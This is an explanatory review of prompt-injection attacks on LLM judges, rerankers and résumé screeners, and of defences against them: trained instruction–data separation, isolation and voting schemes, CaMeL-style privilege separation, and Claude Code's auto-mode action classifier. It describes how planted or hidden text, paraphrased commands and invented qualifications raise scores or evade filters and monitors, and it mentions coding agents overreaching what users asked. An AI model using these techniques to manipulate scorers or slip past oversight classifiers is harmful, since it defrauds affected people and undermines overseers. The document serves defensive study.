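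The conjecture would also explain an earlier result that seems to contradict the study. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) had placed data in the output of a dummy tool, and according to Gros and Gleave only 1% of attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded. But those attacks told the model to ignore its instructions, and the task wasn't judging. The instruction hierarchy ranks whose instructions a model should follow but gives little guidance on whose statements are true, so a model may well ignore a command in a tool's output and still treat a claim there as true.

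Another possibility is that the tool label has little effect on how the models process the text. Gros and Gleave cite measurements by Ye and colleagues in which the model internally represented text written in a user's style as mostly user text, even between tool tags. That would explain why the wrapper failed to help, but not why it did harm.

The wrapper also changed the order of the prompt, which could account for part of the harm. In the single-message layout for mathematics, a short instruction to evaluate the response follows the judged text, while in the tool layout the judged text, which the attacker controls, comes last. Repeating the instruction after the tool result would show how much the order matters.

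### When the software misreads the verdict

Code called a *parser* extracts the verdict from a judge's reply. For ratings, Gros and Gleave first used the benchmark's standard parser, which takes the first number in square brackets. Judges write an explanation before their rating, so when a judge quoted a planted 10 while explaining why the answer deserved a 1, the parser recorded a 10.

They repeated both the search and the test with code that takes the last number instead. The table leaves out Haiku 4.5 because it often wrote its ratings in a form the original parser couldn't read.

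| Judge | One message, first number | One message, last number | Tool wrapper, first number | Tool wrapper, last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21% | 4% | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1% | 82% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 56% | 8% | 60% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 67% | 1% | 66% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 33% | 96% | 95% |

Most of the attacks on Sonnet 4.6 had therefore fooled the parser rather than the judge. Changing one line of code protected that judge far better than any of the five layouts did. The parser's mistakes had also hidden some of the wrapper's harm. The wrapper clearly raised the attacks' success rate in 5 of the 18 comparisons on ratings with the original code, and in 11 with the new code. Using the new figures would raise the overall count from 29 to 35.

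A parser can also make a judge look safer than it is. When Haiku 4.5 was the judge, the code could read between 32% and 72% of its ordinary ratings, depending on the layout, and during attacks an unreadable rating counted as a failed attack. Gros and Gleave therefore excluded Haiku 4.5's three comparisons on this task.

### One text for every question

All the attacks in the study were fixed texts that had to work on every question and contained no real answer. An applicant or a seller would more likely add a sentence to a genuine document, tailor it to the job or the query, and hope for a somewhat better score. Layouts might rank differently against such attacks, and Gros and Gleave leave this to future work.

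Fixed texts are also at a disadvantage in comparisons. If an attacker doesn't know whether their text will be answer A or answer B, and can only demand a win for one of them, they succeed at most half the time. On this task, success rates without the wrapper were at most 10% for every judge except Qwen3-8B. When Gros and Gleave always made the attacker's text answer B and told the attacker so, the wrapper still increased the success rate for GPT-5.4 by about 13 percentage points compared with a single message. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.4-mini.

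The judge's reasoning setting also matters. Most of the models ran at their default, without extended reasoning. In that mode, the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 71% of the time in a single message and 97% with the wrapper. With medium reasoning, the same attacks succeeded 25% and 27% of the time, so the wrapper did almost no harm. But the attacker had developed those texts against the model without reasoning, and a new search might find more effective ones.

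The study is good evidence against assuming that putting untrusted text in a tool result stops a model from following instructions in it. It is weaker evidence that the tool-result wrapper always does harm, and its attack success rates don't predict what a skilled attacker would achieve.

### Training a model to keep instructions and data apart

Developers who can retrain a model can try to teach it the separation. StruQ, the system by Chen, Piet and colleagues, has two parts. A program assembles the prompt with reserved tokens that mark the instruction, the data and the response, and deletes any imitation of them from the data. The model then learns what the tokens mean. Half of its training examples are ordinary. Most of the others have a second instruction planted in the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the first one, and the correct output always answers only the real instruction.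 Training minimises

−log p(y | x),

where x is the prompt with the planted instruction and y the answer to the real one.

On two open models with about 7 billion parameters, this defence cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, with little or no loss of quality. Attacks found by search were harder to stop. On the Llama model, TAP and Greedy Coordinate Gradient both succeeded 97% of the time without the defence. With it, TAP's success rate fell to 9%, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient's fell only to 58%.

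SecAlign, whose authors include two of StruQ's, adds a bad example to each good one. For each prompt x, the model receives the answer to the real instruction, y₊, and the answer to the planted one, y₋. Training minimises

−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), with Δ = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x),

where p₀ is the model before this training and β a constant. The loss has the same form as the one for reward models, and it falls as the model comes to favour the real task over the planted one. This mostly kept the success rate of optimised attacks below 10%, less than a quarter of StruQ's. The gain may be smaller for a scorer that can answer only "correct" or "incorrect". As Chen and colleagues explain, encouraging the right label in a classifier nearly amounts to discouraging the wrong one.

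In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that SecAlign made larger models much worse at using tools, a problem its first tests had missed. In training, the planted instruction always came at the end of the data, so the models learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's request. Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the planted instructions to the beginning, and trains on the model's own answers instead of an older model's. With the position varied, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 84.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, up from 15.5%. Attacks on the finished model succeeded 1.9% of the time in AgentDojo, compared with 14.7% before training. A 2026 revision extends the method to newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B.

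Attacks tailored to the defence work better. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign resists almost all strings found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, then develops attacks that exploit the architecture of models trained this way. Nasr and colleagues used adapted methods to attack 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and found none of them robust.

### Does the training carry over to scoring?

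The StruQ paper uses a résumé scorer as an example of what can go wrong, but its experiments measured whether the model printed a fixed phrase. Meta-SecAlign's six attack benchmarks test instruction following, tool calling and web browsing. The planted text in such tests is an instruction, which the model can safely ignore. SecAlign can't build a training example from a list of skills hidden in a résumé, because it needs a planted instruction to generate the bad answer.

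Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested trained separation on a scoring task. Their model sorted applicants into no match, potential match and strong match, using job advertisements and profiles from LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the applicant moved up at least one category. Their training method, FIDS, plants unrelated instructions in general-purpose texts, none of them résumés, and teaches the model to point them out. They compared FIDS with a one-sentence warning to reject anyone who tries to cheat.

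| Hidden text | No defence | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the scorer | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Invented work experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Keywords from the advertisement | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| False changes to the job's requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

FIDS was trained only on planted instructions, yet it also made attacks that used invented experience succeed less often. These forgeries were easy to recognise, though, because the model received the formatting code that hid the text and labels that called the experience hidden. Software that extracts text from a real PDF usually passes on neither, so an invented job would look like any other job.

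The false job requirements were the most effective attack, and the warning didn't make them less effective. A notice that the position is now open to beginners looks like a message from the employer, which may be why a warning about cheating applicants didn't stop it.

Both defences also made the scorer stricter with honest applicants. It accepted 46.2% of them as at least a potential match without a defence, 33.7% with the warning, 35.9% with FIDS and 26.8% with both. The combination rejected about four in ten of the honest applicants it would otherwise have accepted. Some of the fall in attack success may reflect this strictness rather than recognition of attacks. Mu and colleagues count the extra rejections as errors, though the original verdicts were not necessarily right. Three people with hiring experience judged 61 of the pairs and agreed with one another only slightly more than chance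 would predict.

The effect of the warning again varied widely between models. It cut the success rate of invented experience from 40.0% to 1.3% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 99.6% to 85.9% for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. For GPT-5 at the same setting, it cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 82.6% to 8.4%, so an owner who tested a warning only with hidden instructions could badly overestimate how well it works against invented experience.

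A model that ignored every planted instruction would still read an invented job, written in visible text, as part of the résumé. Barach calls this a problem of truthfulness that separating channels can't solve, because the scorer is supposed to evaluate such claims. The employer would have to check whether the applicant held the job.

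## Can a scorer be kept apart from the text it has to score?

Labels and training both rely on the model to maintain the separation, which it may fail to do. A designer can instead build the separation into the surrounding software, so that a hostile text cannot have certain effects whatever the model does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an LLM agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

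A scorer can't fully follow this rule, because its verdict is the consequence, and the verdict has to depend on the text. Suppose a designer splits the scorer into two steps,

R = g(f(x)),

where f turns the text x into something limited, such as a few numbers, and g computes the verdict R from those numbers alone. An attacker can then obtain only the verdicts that g is able to produce. But the best verdict is always among them, because an honest text must be able to earn it, and a dishonest text earns it too if it makes f return the same numbers. So design can limit what form a text's influence takes and which other texts it affects, but it can't remove the influence.

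### Scoring each text alone

The commands that almost always fooled some rerankers told the model which of several documents to pick, so they depend on the documents sharing a prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues avoid this with a design they call map-reduce, in which a separate model call handles each text and a later step combines the results. For résumé screening, an LLM first derives criteria from the recruiter's request. A separate call then scores each résumé against them, and the last step returns the highest scorers. If a résumé tells the model to ignore everyone who worked at a certain company, the command has no effect because no other applicant appears in that prompt.

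The last step also needs protection, since a fooled model could pass the attack on in its output. The designer can keep LLMs out of that step or have a program check that each result has a harmless form, such as a number.

An applicant can still raise their own score with a hidden sentence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, arguing that a particularly good résumé would have the same effect. That is reasonable for a product review, which anyone can write well. It is less reassuring for a résumé, because an applicant can add a hidden sentence in a minute instead of spending years gaining the experience that a good résumé requires.

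Isolation can even make this kind of attack easier. The attack phrases of Raina and colleagues worked far better on LLM judges that read one text at a time than on judges that compared two, so an owner who stops comparing texts loses that protection. But comparisons gave rerankers little protection, and the better choice therefore depends on which attack the owner expects. One compromise is for the owner to write a single reference text and have the judge compare every text with it, so that no applicant can affect another.

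Scoring each text alone also makes the results less precise. A judge that could rank ten good essays if it read them together may give them all an 8 when it reads them one by one. It also takes one model call per text instead of one per list.

### Outvoting a hostile text

Isolation protects better when several people have written about the same thing, as with product reviews or search results, because the system can limit how much any one text counts. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to answering questions from retrieved passages. Its system, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, has a model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers so that a few corrupted ones can't decide the result.

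The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with one passage per group and a majority vote. Suppose the attacker controls k′ passages. If the most popular answer among the other passages leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes, the attacker can't change the outcome, whatever the hostile passages contain. With nine honest passages and one hostile one, a six-to-three vote among the honest passages is safe, but if they split five to four, the hostile passage could make it a tie.

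Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that occur in at least

min(αn, β)

answers, where n is the number of groups that produced an answer and α and β are settings. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without the passages. For longer answers, another version adds up the probabilities that the groups give to each possible next token. Each probability is at most 1, so one group can shift the total only a little. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the system uses the token that the model would have written without any passages.

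On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew every detail of the defence. The other correct answers have no such guarantee, but many would probably survive a real attack. In tests with two known attacks, including prompt injection, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

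The proof is stronger evidence than a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks, because a better attack can overturn that result. But the proof holds only for a limited number of hostile passages, and the main tests assumed that one passage in ten was hostile. Xiang and colleagues point out that the task is feasible only while useful honest passages outnumber hostile ones.

A shop could apply the same idea to reviews. Suppose a separate, isolated model reads each review of a toaster and rates the toaster out of 10. Ten honest reviews each produce a 3, and the seller adds a fake one that produces a 10. The mean rises to 3.6, but the median stays at 3. The seller would need eleven fake reviews to raise the median to 10, which is inconvenient but possible.

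Voting across passages doesn't protect a scorer that reads a résumé, an essay or a research paper. One person controls the whole text, so there are no trustworthy passages to outvote the malicious ones.

Larger groups of passages give the model more information for each answer but leave fewer votes. Splitting ten passages into pairs gives five answers, so one hostile passage corrupts a fifth of the vote instead of a tenth. Putting all ten in one group is the same as using an ordinary prompt. With one passage per group, the keyword version needs eleven model calls, compared with one for an ordinary system.

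### Two models, only one of which reads the text

Map-reduce is a special case of the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results in variables, and the privileged model refers to the variables by name without receiving their contents.

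CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds stricter controls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call. A retrieved page therefore can't add a step to the plan. If the page supplies a false e-mail address, the policy can stop private data from going there.

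This works well for assistants. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, the set of office tasks, while completing about as many tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as far more secure than spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, with a modest loss of usefulness.

A scorer gains less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to e-mail today's schedule to the user's boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before it reads the calendar, text planted in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the message. A grade is vulnerable in the same way. CaMeL would ensure that the system reads the résumé, grades it and sorts the list, in that order, but the grade would still come from a quarantined model that had read the hostile text.

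CaMeL's records don't help with this either. They would mark every grade as derived from an applicant's document, so a policy that blocked such values would block every grade. The design is still useful if the screening software can do more than grade. It could, for instance, stop a résumé from making the system send out other applicants' details.

A related proposal, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), lets the quarantined model pass on integers, true-or-false values and a few other data types, but never free text. An integer can't contain a command, so it can't inject one into whatever reads it next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar method to explain a ranking in words. The privileged model writes a template in which one candidate has X more years of experience than the others, and a program fills in X from values that quarantined models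 extracted.

### A résumé in five fields

Suppose a quarantined model reduces each résumé to five fields (experience, education, technical skills, languages and management), with a level from 1 to 5 for each, and a program adds up the levels. There are

5⁵ = 3,125

possible outcomes, and none of them carries a command. The résumé can't lower a rival's score or interfere with any later software. False changes to the job's requirements, which fooled the screener of Mu and colleagues more often than any other attack, should also matter less. The model that reads the résumé only records what the applicant offers and doesn't decide who fits the job.

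However, the attacker wants only one of the 3,125 outcomes, a 5 in every field. An attacker can get it by ordering the quarantined model to return five 5s, or by claiming fifteen years of experience, a doctorate and four languages. Even a model that ignored every command would record those claims.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden qualifications may be more reliable than commands, because they can raise a score under almost any architecture, while a command works only if the software has a specific weakness in how it processes text.

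Fields do make a false claim easier to find. The software can show the line it took each level from, and a recruiter can check one line about years of experience much faster than an overall grade of 87. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this kind of attribution for values from quarantined models. It exposes a 5 that nothing in the résumé supports, but not a lie that the applicant wrote in the résumé.

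Fields also lose information that an employer may want. The totals run from 5 to 25, so 10,000 applicants would share 21 possible totals, an average of 476 each, and the employer would need another way to choose among those who tie. An applicant with an unusual career may score low because the fields don't cover what makes them suitable. Someone has to think of the right fields in advance. For product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking an LLM to propose them. The LLM should do this before it reads any reviews, or a review could influence the choice.

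Extraction errors affect honest applicants too. If the model gets each of the five fields right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, about 2,260 of 10,000 applicants would have at least one wrong level.

### Withholding what the scorer doesn't need

A scorer that judges an action rather than a document may not need to see the hostile text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on the user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier decides in place of the user whether a risky command may run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls*, which are the commands the agent wants to run. The software removes everything else the agent wrote, along with the results of earlier tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages.

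Removing the results keeps planted instructions away from the classifier, and removing the agent's words keeps the agent's arguments from leading it to a bad decision. If a file contains an instruction to send secret keys to a web address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the agent's command because the user never asked for that.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less input. With the agent's text and the tool results included, it did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions the user had plainly requested. The chosen version has a drawback too. If the agent tries to delete a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

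The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases of overreach, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The 17% miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier resists injection.

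Anthropic's original account is no longer exact. Its newer documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, confirms that tool results stay out but lists several additional inputs:

- CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent
- a summary of uncommitted changes, before commands that could discard them
- notes that the user's own scripts attach to tool results
- the final report of a helper agent, which may have read hostile pages

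Some of these give an attacker an indirect route. Collaborators on a project may be able to edit CLAUDE.md. A report can quote a web page, and a tool call can include text that the agent copied from the page into a command. The documentation's statement about tool results covers only the requests that Claude Code itself sends, while Anthropic's servers now review the actions in many sessions. The classifier is thus separated from the most obvious source of hostile text, but an outsider can still influence some of what it reads.

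Anthropic added some of the extra context after a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Software can look up such facts itself, so the classifier didn't have to read much more text from outsiders. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

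The same announcement reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from another company. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because almost no attacks succeeded with auto mode off either. The average success rate against the latest Claude models was then only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attacks if each of three models faced all 720.

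Google uses a similar design in its browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a second model that approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes. It receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so a page can't manipulate it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler. A variant of the critic also decides whether a new website is relevant enough for the agent to read. Parker gives no success rates.

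Both companies' classifiers can work without seeing the page because they judge what an agent does after reading it. A reranker or an essay grader has to read the text it scores, so its owner can withhold only parts of that text. A shop could give its reranker a product's price and technical data but not the seller's description, though shoppers' queries often match words that appear only in the description.

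### Hidden text and ResumeShield

A résumé screener can most easily do without the text that no human reader can see. Barach builds on this in ResumeShield, which processes a résumé in four stages. It first keeps only what a browser would display, dropping hidden elements, comments and metadata. It then deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones. Third, it replaces known phrasings of commands with a visible note. Finally, it deletes any imitations of its fence markers and puts the remaining text between the real markers, which label it as data.

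A separate set of detectors looks for hidden text, odd characters and sentences addressed to the screener. It combines the findings into a risk score between 0 and 1. A résumé counts as suspicious if it scores at least 0.3 and malicious if it scores at least 0.7.

The benchmark has 104 artificial résumés, 32 of them clean. Barach placed an instruction in each of the other 72, using nine placement methods. For each method, four résumés use well-known wording and four use paraphrases meant to get past ResumeShield's own filter. An attack succeeds if the screener follows the instruction, raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moves the applicant into the best category.

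| Defence | Attacks that succeed, of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Removing command phrases | 44 |
| Removing hidden text | 24 |
| All three filters | 12 |
| Fence alone | 0 |
| Filters and fence | 0 |

Barach concludes that separation matters more than filtering. But the fence always works on the simulated screener, so the two zero results don't carry over to real models. With real models, a plausible separator can do very badly, as Gros and Gleave's mock tool calls did.

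The filters are more informative because they act before any model reads the résumé. The 12 attacks that got past them are probably the paraphrased commands in text that a browser would display, since there are exactly 12 of those: four in plain text, four with invisible characters and four with look-alike letters. The detectors flagged all but the four in plain text, because the others contained unusual characters.

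Paraphrasing an instruction gets it past a filter that looks for commands, but a detector can still treat hidden text as suspicious, however it is worded. An applicant who wants to avoid both kinds of detector has to leave the instruction in plain view, where a recruiter may read it. Barach calls this a concealment dilemma. It is weaker for documents that people rarely inspect, such as an online shop's thousands of product pages.

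The detectors raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 9%. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them, partly because applicants who use unusual templates may trigger more false alarms. The checks take less than half a millisecond per résumé and add about 55 tokens to the prompt.

Barach acknowledges that the résumés are synthetic and short, and that the same person wrote the attacks and the detectors. ResumeShield also can't yet properly handle PDFs, which offer more places to hide text. This gap is serious because all the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues counted was in PDFs.

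The first stage removes a hidden list of skills just as it removes a hidden command, so a version that worked on PDFs would deal with the most common form of manipulation in real résumés. But an invented job in ordinary visible text passes through all four stages unchanged, and Barach leaves such claims out of the threat model.

### Evidence that the author can't forge

To verify a claim, a scorer needs information that the text's author doesn't control. Code is the clearest example, because the scorer's owner can run it. A comment stating that a program is correct and secure may raise an LLM judge's score, but it doesn't affect whether the program passes a test.

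In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) measured how much such checks help when a system has to choose among several drafts. The system discards any draft that fails one of a few hard checks, such as executed tests for code or the absence of collisions for a robot's plan. It then ranks the remaining drafts by a weighted combination of softer scores, some of which come from models.

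On a secure programming benchmark, combining hard checks with a choice among several drafts raised the safety score by up to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was largest where the first draft was often bad, and close to zero or slightly negative where it was usually good. Adding a model to choose and weight the softer scores for each task made no measurable difference, because the surviving drafts scored so similarly that new weights rarely changed which one was selected. The experiments included no attacks, so they show that hard checks improve selection, but not how much those checks reduce manipulation.

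Checks such as software tests should help, provided that a failed check can exclude a draft. Suppose an owner instead averages the scores, giving the tests a weight of 30% and an LLM judge 70%. A broken program with a planted instruction gets 0 from the tests and 10 from the judge, for an average of 7. A working program that gets 10 from the tests and 4 from the judge averages 5.8 and loses. Excluding programs that fail the tests would prevent this, however highly the judge scored them.

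Hard checks cover only what someone has formalised. Ramesh and Huang point out that code can compile without errors and still fail to do what the task requires. Software can likewise confirm that a cited document exists, but not that it supports the claim. Whoever writes the code must also be unable to change the tests, and preferably unable to read them, or they can write code that passes only those tests.

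Mathematics has an even stricter check, a proof checker that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. The persuasive language that raised LLM judges' scores for wrong solutions has no effect on it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

Shops and search engines can use their own records. In experiments by Caville and colleagues, the attacker invented review counts and star ratings for a tour operator. A ranker that took these figures from the review platform's database would not have used the invented ones. Platforms can also accept reviews only from customers who have a recorded purchase. A seller can get around this by buying their own product, but then every fake review costs money.

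For applicants, the equivalent is a credential signed by its issuer. A university can sign a digital diploma with a secret key, and an employer can check the signature with the matching public key. If the applicant changes the grade, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the university awarded the degree, but it doesn't show that the holder is competent.

In the five-field example, verified records might cover experience and education but not the other three fields. An applicant who deserves a 2 in every field should score 10 in total. Lying can raise the total to 25 if no fields are verified, or to 19 if those two are. That is an improvement, but 19 may still be enough for an interview.

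Checking every claim of 10,000 applicants by hand would cost more than the automated screening saves. The employer can instead check only the applicants at the top of the list, as long as it continues down the list whenever someone fails. If 1% of applicants lie and all of them outrank every honest applicant, the top 100 are all liars, and checking only the top 20 would find no one honest. To get 20 honest finalists, the employer would have to check 120 people, assuming that the checks expose every lie.
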